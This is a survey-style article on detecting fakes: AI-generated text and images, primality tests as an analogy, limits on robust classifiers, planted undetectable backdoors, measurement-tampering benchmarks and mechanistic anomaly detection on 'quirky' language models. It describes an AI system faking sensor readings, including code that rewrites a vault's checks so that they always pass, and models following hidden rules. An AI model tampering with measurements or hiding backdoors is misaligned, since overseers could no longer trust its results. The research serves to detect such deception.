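| Mixed text (MIRAGE) | 89.1% | 11.9% | 4.2% | 78.4% |

All the detectors in a column judged the same texts. The detector trained on peer reviews caught 3.4% of the machine-written texts in MAGE, barely more than random flagging would. MAGE's own detector caught 80.1% of them, so the distance was at least 0.79 and the bound does not explain the other detector's failure. The same holds in every column. A detector may owe some of its success on its own benchmark to quirks of that benchmark, but the texts do differ in ways the other detectors had not learned.

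A high AUROC can hide poor detection at low false positive rates. The detector trained on MIRAGE had an AUROC of 0.920 on academic text but caught only 4.2% of the machine-written texts at a 1% false positive rate. It usually scored machine text higher than human text, but a small share of human texts scored higher than most machine texts, and a strict threshold has to be above those human scores.

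A change of subject alone can greatly reduce detection rates. Shen and colleagues trained detectors on nine of MAGE's ten kinds of text and tested them on the tenth, keeping the language models the same. At a 1% false positive rate, the detectors caught an average of 58.8% of machine-written texts, and 27.4% for one set of news articles. They were also badly overconfident, giving 60% of the human texts of the omitted kinds at least a 95% probability of being machine-written.

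Pooling several benchmarks helped but left a large gap. Labelled examples of the new kind of text helped more. Adapting the detector with ten human and ten machine-written examples, then combining the adapted detector with the original, raised the average from 58.8% to 69.0%. In another test, the detector had to label essays from English-language exams as human, machine-written or mixed. Further training on labelled exam essays raised its accuracy from 72.7% to 91.5%. Overlap between real and fake text could not have caused the errors that these examples removed.

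Detectors sometimes perform well on new text. Without adaptation, the detector trained on MAGE caught 89.6% of the machine-written answers in an early collection of ChatGPT's responses.

### Misplaced thresholds

Those rates assume someone has set the threshold using human texts of the new kind. In practice, developers usually set it once. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) tested detectors with a fixed threshold, using balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on human texts and accuracy on machine-written ones. A RoBERTa detector scored 99.5% on question answering like that in its training data, but averaged 77.9% across five other kinds of text. An older model, BERT, averaged 79.6%. The best variant, which used a newer model and added measures such as readability and vocabulary, reached 85.9%.

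RoBERTa wrongly flagged 52% of human Wikipedia texts but none of the human texts from arXiv, a collection of scientific papers. BERT, trained on the same data, wrongly flagged 10% of the Wikipedia texts and 42% of the arXiv texts. Each model did well on the kind of text that the other often misclassified, so neither kind was inherently hard to classify.

Morloher and colleagues separate two causes of such errors: a poorly chosen threshold and a limited ability to tell real from fake. They tested detectors on 1,199 local news articles written by humans and 3,597 written by language models. At its default threshold, a RoBERTa detector trained on varied text caught only 48% of the machine-written articles, but it flagged just one human article. Its AUROC was 0.995, which means it could separate the two kinds almost perfectly, and a lower threshold would have caught most of the fakes. Another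 version, trained mainly on questions and answers, caught nearly all the machine-written articles but also flagged 43% of the human ones. Its AUROC was 0.806, so no threshold would have made it nearly as good as the first.

Lowering the first detector's threshold everywhere would not work either, because the threshold that was too strict for news already flagged 17% of the human-written Wikipedia introductions. Morloher and colleagues suggest that formal, factual writing resembles machine text to the detector, although they did not test this on the flagged texts as a group. If they are right, most of the people falsely accused would be those who write in that style.

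Shortening texts can reduce the distance between the two distributions but can't increase it, because a detector given the full text could ignore the part that was cut. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) cut texts to 50 words. The detection rate of Fast-DetectGPT, which relies on the probability a language model assigns to each word, fell from 72% to 32% at a 1% false positive rate. A related detector, Binoculars, stayed about as accurate as before, so the 50 words still contained enough evidence.

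A third detector, RADAR, had its detection rate rise from 24% to 74%, but at the same threshold it also flagged 61% of human texts of that length. The difference between the two rates, which is what matters under the bound, fell from about 23 points to 13. Shill and Nandi also found that, for eight of nine detectors, the choice of language model affected the results more than any alteration of the text they tried.

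### Images from unfamiliar generators

Detectors of generated images show the same pattern. In *Where Detectors Fail*, Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026) trained a standard image network to separate photographs from images made by one generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its balanced accuracy was 99.8% on new images from that generator and 99.7% on images from the next version. On images from three less closely related generators, it was between 50% and 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

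The PROBE method trains a detector on images that lie near the detector's own boundary between real and generated. It adjusts an image generator until the detector tends to classify the generator's images as real, while a penalty keeps each image similar to the one the original generator would have made. The detector then trains on these images with the label "generated". As in adversarial training, nobody has to add the labels by hand.

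One round raised the detector's average balanced accuracy on seven benchmarks from 63.5% to 78.1%. A stronger detector, built on the large image network DINOv2, improved from 87.4% to 93.9%. For the standard network, a second round added only 1.3 points and a third added 0.7.

On five of the benchmarks, PROBE raised the average from 62.9% to 76.0%. Extra images from the unmodified generator raised it only to 67.5%, so more data alone does not explain the gain. Altering the pixels of ordinary generated images to mislead the detector raised it to 70.6%.

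The method did not help the standard network on images from BigGAN, an older type of generator. The network's balanced accuracy was 50.0% before and 49.4% after. The DINOv2 version reached 95.0% on the same images. The distance between the real and fake distributions is at least twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so it was at least 0.90 here, and overlap does not explain the standard network's failure.

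A greater variety of generators also helps. Cao and colleagues kept the total number of boundary images constant and drew them from one, two or three generators. Average balanced accuracy was 78.1%, 78.9% and 80.2%, respectively. Park and Owens (2025) built a much larger collection, covering 4,803 generators. According to *REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026), they used it to show that detectors generalise better as the number and diversity of training generators grow.

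The best recent detectors score well on images from generators absent from their training data. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector called FOX on 14 such generators. FOX's mean AUROC was 0.974, while the other detectors averaged between 0.51 and 0.94. FOX did worst on Adobe's Firefly, but its AUROC of 0.900 there still implies a distance of at least 0.55 between the distributions of real and fake images.

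FOX builds on DINOv3, a network that learned general visual features before seeing any labels for this task. How its developers chose when to stop training also affected how well it worked on other generators. Every version they compared had an AUROC of at least 0.994 on new images from the training source, so their scores there barely differed. Choosing the version that did best on that source gave an AUROC of 0.950 on five other generators, while choosing with the help of images from a separate collection gave 0.997. A few labelled images from elsewhere can therefore help even if the detector never trains on them.

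### When no detector does well

A benchmark can be hard because its real and generated images are deliberately similar. Gushchin and colleagues built REALIS from 1.43 million images, using 42 generators. They wrote a description of each real image and had several generators make images from it, so a detector could not succeed by recognising the subject. For the hardest part of the dataset, they kept images whose content and quality were about as common among real images as among generated images.

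The detector RINE had an AUROC of 0.973 on an older benchmark but only 0.547 on this hardest part. After training on REALIS, it reached 0.851, so its earlier training data caused much of the original failure. Closely matching the content lowered the average AUROC of existing detectors only from 0.826 to 0.809, and restricting the set to the most difficult generators lowered it further to 0.723. The generators evidently leave traces that comparing content and quality does not capture.

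Real and generated images are more likely to overlap in distribution online, where images have often been compressed, resized or otherwise processed. Applying the same processing to both can never increase the distance between their distributions, and it may destroy the traces that a detector needs. In the extreme case, shrinking every image to a single grey pixel would remove nearly all the evidence.

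On processed images from the hardest part of REALIS, the best detector had an AUROC of 0.752 even after training on the dataset. This result shows only that the total variation distance between the real and fake distributions is at least 0.30. If the true distance is close to 0.30, no detector can catch more than about 31% of the fakes at a 1% false positive rate, however many labelled examples it has. But the true distance could also be close to 1, which would mean that a nearly perfect detector exists but nobody has found it.

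## When a difference exists but no efficient test is known

A detector of fakes can fail for three reasons. Real and fake items may follow nearly the same distribution, so no detector can do well. They may differ in a way that takes more labelled examples to learn than anyone has. Or the examples may contain enough information to identify a good detector, but finding or running it takes too much computation. The total variation distance between real and fake items does not reflect this last obstacle, because it measures how well the best possible detector can do, however slow that detector is.

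Prime numbers are a clear example. No number is both prime and composite, so the distance between the two groups is 1, the maximum, and anyone with enough time can label examples correctly. But until the 1970s nobody knew a fast and reliable way to tell large primes from all the composite numbers that resemble them.

### A test that some composite numbers pass

A prime is a whole number above 1 that has no divisors except 1 and itself. Every other whole number above 1 is composite. Checking a 300-digit number by trying possible divisors could take about 10^150 divisions. The Fermat primality test is far faster. It uses a theorem that Pierre de Fermat stated in 1640: if n is prime, then for every whole number a,

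a^n ≡ a (mod n).

This means a^n and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. To test n, a program picks a random a below n, called the base, and checks whether the remainders agree. Repeated squaring keeps the work to at most about 2,000 multiplications for a 300-digit number.

For example, 2^7 = 128 leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 7, so 7 passes with base 2. But 2^15 = 32,768 leaves a remainder of 8 on division by 15, so 15 must be composite. A composite number can also pass by luck, as 341 (11 × 31) does with base 2, though it fails with base 3. According to the Computational Complexity blog post *Factoring Carmichael Numbers* (2025), if a composite number fails for at least one base with which it shares no factor, it fails for at least half of all such bases. Testing a few more random bases therefore usually shows that such a number is composite.

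The exceptions are Carmichael numbers, which are composite but pass for every base. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. We can see why it passes for any base a by considering the three prime factors separately.

If 3 divides a, it also divides a^561, so a^561 ≡ a (mod 3). If 3 does not divide a, Fermat's theorem gives a² ≡ 1 (mod 3). Since 560 = 2 × 280, a^560 ≡ 1 and a^561 ≡ a (mod 3). The same argument works for 11, because 560 = 10 × 56, and for 17, because 560 = 16 × 35. So the primes 3, 11 and 17 all divide a^561 − a, and therefore their product, 561, does too.

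*The Prime Wavelet Tree* (2026) gives the general rule that a composite number n is a Carmichael number exactly when it has no repeated prime factor and p − 1 divides n − 1 for every prime factor p. A prime meets the same condition trivially, because its only prime factor is itself. Primes and Carmichael numbers therefore both pass the test, though for different reasons.

Another common version of the test checks whether a^(n−1) ≡ 1 (mod n). *Lectures notes on number theory for computer science* (2026) shows that this version detects that 561 is composite with base 3, since 3^560 leaves a remainder of 375 when divided by 561. Base 3 works only because 3 is a factor of 561, and a random base is very unlikely to share a factor with a Carmichael number whose prime factors are all large.

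### A search that returns only fakes

The rule "passes for every base" classifies ordinary numbers extremely well. There are 78,498 primes and 43 Carmichael numbers below one million, so the rule misclassifies only 43 numbers in that range. These fakes are even rarer among larger numbers. Shallue and Webster (2024) counted 49,679,870 of them below 10^22 in *Advances in Tabulating Carmichael Numbers*, or one for about every 4 trillion primes. A random sample of a billion numbers below 10^22 has roughly a 1 in 200,000 chance of containing even one.

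Now suppose someone uses the rule to search for the smallest number above 3 that is divisible by 3 and passes for every base. The search rejects 6, 9, 12 and so on until it reaches 561, which passes. Continuing the search never turns up a prime, because every multiple of 3 above 3 is composite, so every number that passes is a fake, specifically a Carmichael number. *The Carmichael numbers up to 10^18* counts 1,967 of these fakes below 10^18.

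The computer scientist Paul Christiano discussed this kind of search in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (2022), published by the Alignment Research Center, a theoretical AI safety group he founded. He imagines people who notice that many numbers pass the Fermat test and invent the concept "prime" to explain it. If they then search for a passing number with an additional property that is rare among primes but common among composites, they may get a Carmichael number. People whose only definition of "prime" is the Fermat test would have no reason to reject a multiple of 3 that passes it, although anyone who knows what "prime" means can see that it is a bad candidate.

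Labelling the hits as fakes and retraining would not help much. The rule "passes for every base and is not a multiple of 3" fits the new labels perfectly, but it excludes only the 0.14% of the 1,401,644 Carmichael numbers below 10^18 that are multiples of 3. A search for multiples of 5 above 5 would then return 1,105, which is also a Carmichael number.

### How the Miller–Rabin test repairs the mistake

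The Miller–Rabin test, which Gary Miller and Michael Rabin developed between 1976 and 1980, looks at intermediate steps that the Fermat test ignores. For an odd number n, it works as follows:

1. Write n − 1 as 2^s × d, where d is odd.
2. Pick a random base a and compute the remainder of a^d on division by n.
3. Square the result s times, taking the remainder each time. The last value is the remainder of a^(n−1).
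4. Declare n composite if the last value is not 1, or if a 1 appears immediately after any value other than 1 or n − 1.

The last step works because if x² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n, then n divides (x − 1)(x + 1). If n is prime, it must divide one of those factors, so x can only be 1 or n − 1, but a composite n can divide the product without dividing either factor.

For 561, n − 1 is 2^4 × 35. With base 29, the sequence is 164, 529, 463, 67, 1. The 1 follows 67, which is neither 1 nor 560, so 561 is composite. This step also reveals factors of 561, because 561 divides 66 × 68 and shares the factor 33 with 66 and 17 with 68. Only 10 of the 560 possible bases fail to show that 561 is composite. For any odd composite number, at most a quarter of the bases fail, so the chance that 20 random bases all fail is less than one in a trillion.

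Computational Complexity points out that whenever the test exposes a Carmichael number, it also yields a factor in this way. So in this case a program can detect the hidden difference and also find the factors quickly. That is unusual, since nobody knows an efficient way to factor large numbers in general on ordinary computers.

### Why examples alone might not lead to the better test

A learner trained on random numbers would probably never see a Carmichael number, so nothing in its data would favour Miller–Rabin over the simpler Fermat test. Even with plenty of labelled Carmichael numbers, it would have to find the better rule. Christiano sees no obvious way to convert the Fermat test into Miller–Rabin automatically. Miller–Rabin is also more complex, so learning it from scratch could be much harder than learning the Fermat test. People had Fermat's theorem for more than three centuries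 before anyone found a fast test that also catches Carmichael numbers.

He thinks another test may be easier to reach. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published a fast primality test based on the fact that, for a prime n,

(X + a)^n ≡ X^n + a (mod n),

where X is a variable. This is close to Fermat's condition with the number a replaced by the expression X + a. Carmichael numbers fail it. For example, the coefficient of X³ in (X + 1)^561 is 29,269,240, which is not a multiple of 561. Writing out the whole expression would take too long for large n, so the practical test treats X^r as 1 for some small r.

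Christiano wants a general method that takes the Fermat test and a short hint, such as which parts of the test to randomise, and produces a stronger test. The hint would have to be shorter than the Fermat test, since otherwise it could contain the stronger test.

Mathematicians found Miller–Rabin by reasoning about what a prime is, not by fitting examples, and AI models can reason about this too. The blogger tried several AI models in 2025, and none gave the method for factoring Carmichael numbers with this test. A reader later reported that the newer Gemini 3 had given it, although it may have found an existing discussion online. However, such reasoning starts from an exact definition of "prime", and most categories people care about have no exact definition.

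### Can an efficient test always tell distinct mechanisms apart?

Christiano's interest in primes comes from a problem with AI systems that choose actions by predicting their results. Such a system may predict reassuring sensor readings because things will go well, or because someone will tamper with the sensors. He hopes that an efficient test can always distinguish two sufficiently different mechanisms that lead a computation to the same output. A counterexample would be a function that can output 1 for two clearly distinct reasons, with no efficient way to tell which reason applies to a given input.

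He estimated a roughly 20% chance that some formal version of this conjecture is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering. His probability that some version is true, whether or not it is strong enough, could be higher.

He argued for the conjecture on the grounds that it would be strange if a hidden structure could affect a computation's output without being detectable. He also knew of no counterexample. Primality came closest, but good primality tests exist.

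Against it, he notes that a claim about every possible computation is very strong, so failing to find counterexamples is weak evidence. Counterexamples are also hard to recognise without a precise definition of "distinct mechanisms". And some computations respond to a structure without revealing it. The Fermat test can show that a number is composite without finding any of its factors, and calculating a determinant can show that a group of workers can all get suitable jobs without showing who should get which job.

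If the conjecture is false for sensor tampering, the problem would remain even if honest reports always earned the highest reward, because a system cannot learn to report a difference that no efficient procedure can detect. Inspecting the system's internal workings would not help either.

Some readers replied that the Fermat example shows only a lack of ability, because a system that has never seen a Carmichael number lacks the relevant data, and developers can collect more. This is reasonable if someone can recognise the new fakes. But a search can exploit the mistake without understanding it, because it needs only a prediction that a number will pass.

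Readers also distinguished between whether an efficient test exists and whether there is a method for finding it. An efficient test for primes exists, but nobody has an automatic way to derive it from the Fermat test. No method is likely to work on every program, because people can deliberately scramble a program so that its logic is very hard to recover. Christiano's preferred version therefore allows a hint that is no harder to learn than the program itself.

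### Later work on the conjecture

In 2025 the center published a related but more precise conjecture in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. It concerns reversible circuits, which turn each string of 3n bits into a different string of 3n bits. Suppose that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle of all the strings, the probability of this would be about

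(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

For n = 10, that is about 1 in 10^445. The conjecture is that any circuit with this property has it because of some structure that a short string can describe. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has the property because it turns final zeros into ones. More formally, some efficient checker should accept every circuit that has the property when given a suitable short string, but for 99% of random circuits, no string should make it accept.

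This would support the belief that surprising behaviour has an explanation a program can check, but it would not directly show that a program can find the explanation or use it to classify a new input. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* shows that a weak version of the conjecture implies much stronger ones, given one more assumption. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have proved or refuted either this conjecture or Christiano's.

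Experiments so far do not settle the matter. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), many detectors of unusual internal processing had AUROCs near or below 0.5 on a set of science questions. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) estimates whether a new output depends on a network's parameters in the same way as trusted examples do. An efficient detector could exist even if the ones tested fail, and a detector that succeeds may work only for the mechanisms it was tested on.

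### Five explanations for missing robust classifiers

Researchers have proved more about the computational limits on robust classifiers, which stay correct when an attacker slightly changes the input. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four reasons why nobody had managed to train such classifiers. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, added another. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, describe the result as five possible worlds:

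1. No robust classifier exists.
2. Robust classifiers exist, but all of them are too slow to run.
3. A fast robust classifier exists, but learning it takes too many examples.
4. A reasonable number of examples is enough, but learning from them takes too much computation.
5. A fast learning method exists, and nobody has found it yet.

Here "fast" means that running time grows at most as a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. People recognise objects in natural images quickly, and small changes rarely fool them, which is evidence against the first two worlds for such images.

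An accurate classifier can exist but be too slow to use. Suppose a mint prints 200 random bits on each banknote. A forger picks 100 random bits for each note and expands them to 200 with a pseudorandom generator, a program whose output no efficient test can distinguish from random bits. The forger can produce at most 2^100 of the 2^200 possible strings, so a detector that checks a note against all of them would almost never make a mistake. The total variation distance between real and forged strings is at least 1 − 2^(−100). But at a trillion strings per second, checking them all would take about 40 billion years, and every efficient detector does hardly better than chance.

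Bubeck, Lee and colleagues use the same construction, which assumes that pseudorandom generators exist. Most cryptographers believe this, but nobody has proved it. The construction is not obviously a counterexample to Christiano's conjecture, because the conjecture is about different reasons for one computation's output, not different sources of its inputs.

### Enough examples, too much computation

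Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn argue that a shortage of examples is probably not the main obstacle to learning a robust classifier. Suppose one of a finite set F of classifiers is robust. A learner with unlimited time can try every classifier in F, count its mistakes under the worst permitted changes to the inputs, and choose the best. The number of examples needed grows only with ln|F|, as in the ordinary sample-size guarantee. A similar result holds for infinitely many possible distributions if neural networks of limited size can approximate them all. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues found that, in a simplified problem with d-dimensional inputs, robustness needs at least about √d examples. This method needs at most about d for the same problem, but the learner may have to try an impractically large number of classifiers.

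They also constructed a task in which a simple linear rule classifies ordinary inputs well and a modest number of examples is enough to determine a robust classifier. However, any learner in the statistical query model needs exponentially many steps to find that classifier. Such a learner uses only approximate averages over the data, never individual examples. The model covers most common training methods, including those used for neural networks, but not nearest-neighbour methods. The proof doesn't rely on unproven cryptographic assumptions, but it applies only to learners in this model.

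Bubeck, Lee and colleagues removed that restriction by using a pseudorandom generator with a secret key. The key is a pair of large primes, p and q, whose product is N. Anyone who knows p and q can quickly distinguish the generator's output from random bits. A learner who sees only labelled examples can't do so in a reasonable time, even though it needs only about as many examples as the key has bits to determine the key. This assumes that deciding whether certain numbers are squares modulo N is hard without knowing the factors of N. A large quantum computer could factor N and break the scheme.

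In a variant, each input also includes one bit that reveals its label. A learner quickly finds this shortcut and classifies ordinary inputs perfectly, but an attacker can flip the bit. The classifier then needs the hidden difference, which it cannot learn efficiently. More labelled examples would not help, but giving the learner p and q would solve the problem immediately.

Degwekar and colleagues found that the fast robust classifier in this construction tolerates only a few altered bits. They built other tasks with a fast robust classifier that tolerates changes to an eighth of the input but is still hard to learn. This result assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. They also built tasks that have a fast ordinary classifier but whose only robust classifiers are slow. That result assumes only that some functions are hard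 to compute on typical inputs.

They doubt that natural tasks are like this. They prove that any task with a fast robust classifier that is hard to learn would provide a one-way function and, if the task has some further properties, a weak form of public-key cryptography. It would be very surprising if photographs of cats and dogs provided cryptography, so they suggest that for natural tasks researchers may not have found the right learning method. However, their definition of "hard to learn" is strict, because it requires a single efficient attacker to defeat every efficient learner. A task could be hard in a weaker sense without providing any cryptography. The argument also offers little reassurance about deliberate fakes, because a forger can choose to use cryptography.

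### When the attacker also has limited time

Computational limits can also help the defender. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) start with a classifier vulnerable to small changes and attach to each input a short digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The new classifier rejects any input whose signature does not match. An attacker can still find a change that would fool the original classifier, but cannot sign the changed input without the key.

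Adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker with unlimited time could find them by trying every possible signature, but a realistic attacker can't. In another version, the classifier must always give an answer, and its error rate is almost zero against efficient attackers but about 50% against unlimited ones. These results assume that secure signatures exist. Garg and colleagues prove that some such assumption is necessary, because any gap between efficient and unlimited attackers implies that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve on typical inputs.

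Ordinary photographs do not come with signatures, so the result does not make existing image classifiers safer. A mint could sign its serial numbers to stop forgers from inventing new ones, but forgers could still copy a genuine note together with its signature.

### A classifier that only seems robust

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that someone who receives a trained classifier may have no efficient way to check that it is robust. Whoever trains the classifier can secretly give every input a nearby adversarial example, and no efficient test can distinguish this classifier from a robust one. Measuring its accuracy on ordinary inputs or running a standard set of attacks will not reveal the weakness.

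So no efficient procedure can approve every robust classifier and reject all others, because such a procedure would tell the two apart.

The result has different versions depending on how much access the examiner has. If the examiner can only submit inputs and see the answers, the result covers any classifier and assumes that secure digital signatures exist. If the examiner can see the whole network and its training data, the proofs cover only certain simple training methods and assume that specific mathematical problems are hard. The claim about robust classifiers also assumes that a training method can produce them.

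In all versions, the trainer hides the weakness on purpose, so they do not show that ordinary training produces undetectable weaknesses. They also do not rule out an efficient procedure that certifies some robust classifiers and is inconclusive on the rest. Existing methods can prove, for some individual inputs, that no change up to a certain size will alter a classifier's answer.

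## Fakes that pass every measurement

Someone who can taste a papaya or factor a number can label fakes correctly. But sometimes the only label available is a measurement, such as a camera image or a test result, and a good fake gets the same label as a real positive. More examples labelled this way only teach a classifier to predict the measurement.

Researchers often illustrate the problem with a diamond in a vault watched by cameras. Suppose a developer wants a classifier that reads a plan for guarding the vault and predicts whether the diamond will still be there afterwards. The labels come from the cameras. In 10% of the training cases, a thief took the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of each camera, so the label is "safe". The rule "the diamond is in the vault" gets those cases wrong according to the labels, so its training error stays near 10% however many cases the developer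 collects. The rule "the cameras show a diamond" makes no errors, so training favours it.

The developer could instead train only on plans simple enough for people to rule out tampering. Those labels are correct, but both rules fit them perfectly. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) call the correct generalisation underspecified in such cases. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee et al. train several rules that all fit the labelled examples but disagree about new inputs. They then choose one using extra information, such as a few labels for the new inputs, but nobody has those labels for the vault.

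### Four datasets of tampered measurements

Roger and colleagues built their 2023 benchmark to test how well detectors work without those labels. They were concerned about measurement tampering, in which an AI system makes several measurements look good without achieving the outcome they are meant to measure. Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part that includes fakes. Detectors train on the measurements from both parts but never on the true labels of the untrusted examples. Their score is the AUROC for distinguishing real positives from fakes.

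| Dataset | Outcome to detect | Measurements | Fakes among all training examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diamond | A diamond is still in a simulated vault | Three checks of the vault's contents | 8% |
| Stories | An AI in a story earns its target profit | An auditor checks the bank's website, phones the bank and examines transactions | 13% |
| Text properties | A text meets a stated condition | Three features that editing should add if the condition holds | 2% |
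| Function correctness | A program does what its description asks | Five to ten test cases | 4.5% |

The simulated vault is a short Python program. Its three checks test whether the shiniest object is as shiny as a diamond, whether the hardest object is as hard as a diamond, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one fake, the code removes the diamond, leaves a rock that is just as hard, and rewrites the other two checks so that they always pass. In a fake from the last dataset, a program that should add two numbers doubles the first one instead. It passes both of its tests, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

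All the main techniques start with a language model trained to predict the measurements. To predict them well, the model may have to work out whether the diamond is there, and a detector could then use that information. Three of the techniques train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations:

- Probing for evidence of tampering separates trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements disagree, since a disagreement may be the result of a failed attempt to tamper.
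- Dirtiness probing separates trusted positives from untrusted examples that pass every measurement, in the hope that fakes look stranger than real positives.
- Probing after concept erasure removes the direction in the activations that indicates whether all the measurements are positive, then trains a probe on the trusted examples.

The fourth technique, exclusion fine-tuning, trains the whole model to predict each measurement using all the data. It also trains the model to predict whether all the measurements are positive, but for this task it excludes the untrusted examples that pass every measurement, because any of them could be a fake.

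Roger and colleagues compared these techniques with simple baselines, such as training on the trusted examples alone. They also trained a probe on the true labels to show how well a detector could do with that information.

### How well the techniques worked

On the diamond dataset, probing for evidence of tampering had an AUROC of 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. Four techniques beat the baselines. Roger and colleagues write in one place that the techniques did not come close to the ceiling, but in another that four of them did. They also found that exclusion fine-tuning may not work for the reason they had in mind, because a simpler version that left out the suspect examples altogether did about as well, at 0.90.

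On the stories, the probe trained on true labels was almost perfect. The three probing techniques beat the baselines but fell well short of that. A probe trained only on the easier, trusted stories had an AUROC clearly below 0.5 on the harder, untrusted ones, so it tended to rank fakes above real positives even though its training labels were all correct. This may be partly because the trusted stories were written in very simple English, while in many untrusted ones the AI made real money through hacking or forgery.

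Probing for evidence of tampering also beat the baselines on text properties, though it did not reach the ceiling. On function correctness, nothing beat the simple baselines by much. The language model had trouble even predicting whether a program would pass all the tests (AUROC 0.80), so it may not have identified which programs were correct. The models in these experiments were small by current standards, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. Larger models might contain more of the information a detector needs.

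A detector can learn from botched tampering if it leaves measurements that contradict each other, as when a thief hacks only one of two cameras. In code, disagreement between tests is poor evidence of tampering, because an honest programmer's mistake can also make a program pass some tests and fail others. And an adversary whose attempts always succeed completely leaves no disagreement to learn from.

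In another version of the stories, each story stated whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering, and probing for such evidence stopped working. The probe could have learned to detect "the auditor will notice something" instead of "someone tampered", in which case it would miss perfect fakes, because the auditor notices nothing when a fake is perfect.

Using a detector also requires a threshold, which is hard to set without labelled fakes. To set one for the diamond dataset, Roger and colleagues fitted two bell curves to the unlabelled scores, one for fakes and one for real positives. They aimed to let through 5% of the fakes, and the two best probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%. Setting the threshold this way would be harder if there were several kinds of fakes with different scores. They did not train any system to evade the detectors, so the results do not show how the detectors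 would perform against a system searching for fakes that pass them.

Even so, *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* argues that detecting tampering is more likely to work than solving the broader problem of training a strong model on labels from a weaker one.

### Asking why a model makes its prediction

Christiano's group, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposed looking at how a model reaches a prediction as well as what it predicts. ARC's 2022 *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the idea using the vault. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", which means extracting information that a model has computed internally.

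Suppose a model predicts what the cameras will show. Developers collect cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault, and look for an explanation of why the model predicts a diamond in those cases. For instance, the model might represent light reflecting from a stable arrangement of atoms, so that the image stays the same from one frame to the next. When the model predicts a diamond in a new case, they check whether the same explanation applies.

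If a robber swaps the diamond for a replica between two frames, the image stays the same because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. ARC argues that this explanation differs from the normal one even if the replica matches the diamond atom for atom. Normally the pattern of atoms persists because nothing disturbs them much, whereas in the robbery someone moved all of them and carefully restored the pattern.

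In mathematical terms, f(x) is the model's prediction for an input x, and E[f] is its average over the trusted cases. For a new input x*, the method asks how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the mechanisms that explain variation among the trusted cases. This is different from asking whether x* is unusual. A model may process a strange input in its normal way, or an ordinary-looking input in an abnormal way.

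The plan needs a precise definition of "explanation", which ARC did not have when it made the proposal. ARC wanted something weaker than a mathematical proof, because it did not expect to prove why a complex model behaves as it does. It also thought there was a good chance that the explanations would be impossible to find, even with a good definition. Experiments have therefore used simpler substitutes, such as checking whether a model's activations look normal.

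### Alice, Bob and quirky models

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested such substitutes on two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers trained the models to answer questions correctly when the prompt named a character like "Alice" and to use an unreliable rule when it named one like "Bob". The unreliable rule sometimes gives the right answer, so the answer alone does not show which method the model used.

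The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with Alice-like names, then had to separate Alice-like from Bob-like cases on hard questions with new names. The research group EleutherAI had achieved an average AUROC of 0.95 on an earlier version of the task that used only the two original names. A detector could succeed on that version by checking for the word "Alice". Varying the names made several of the tasks harder.

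The table shows selected results from the 2025 study. Each figure is the best AUROC for that task among detectors given only trusted examples.

| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.957 | 0.558 (quirk not learned) |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.952 | 0.583 (quirk not learned) |
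| Sentiment of a text | 0.760 | 0.741 |
| Science | 0.642 | 0.572 (quirk not learned) |

No detector worked well on every task and model. The table makes detection look better than it would be in practice, because it shows the best detector for each task, chosen after the results were known. The best single detector averaged 0.852 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama. Giving detectors access to the unlabelled test inputs raised the best averages to 0.936 and 0.791.

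Some of the low scores have other explanations. On three tasks, Llama never learned to treat Alice and Bob differently, so there was nothing for a detector to find. On the science task, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of easy questions and "false" for over 99% of hard ones, an extreme shift that the researchers had not intended. But on the sentiment task, both models learned to treat Alice and Bob differently, and the detectors still did poorly.

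Using more detectors may not help much. The scores of two common activation-based detectors had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers of the network, so they tended to fail in the same places. Detectors based on how much each part of the network affected the answer were less similar, with a correlation of 0.60, but combining the two kinds in simple ways did not improve results.

The 2026 method in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* did better on the cases it was tested on. It makes hundreds or more small changes to a network's parameters and records how each one affects the network's error on trusted examples and on a new input. The error on the new input is how far the network's answer moves from its original answer. If the errors rise and fall together, the new answer probably depends on the same parts of the network as the answers on trusted examples.

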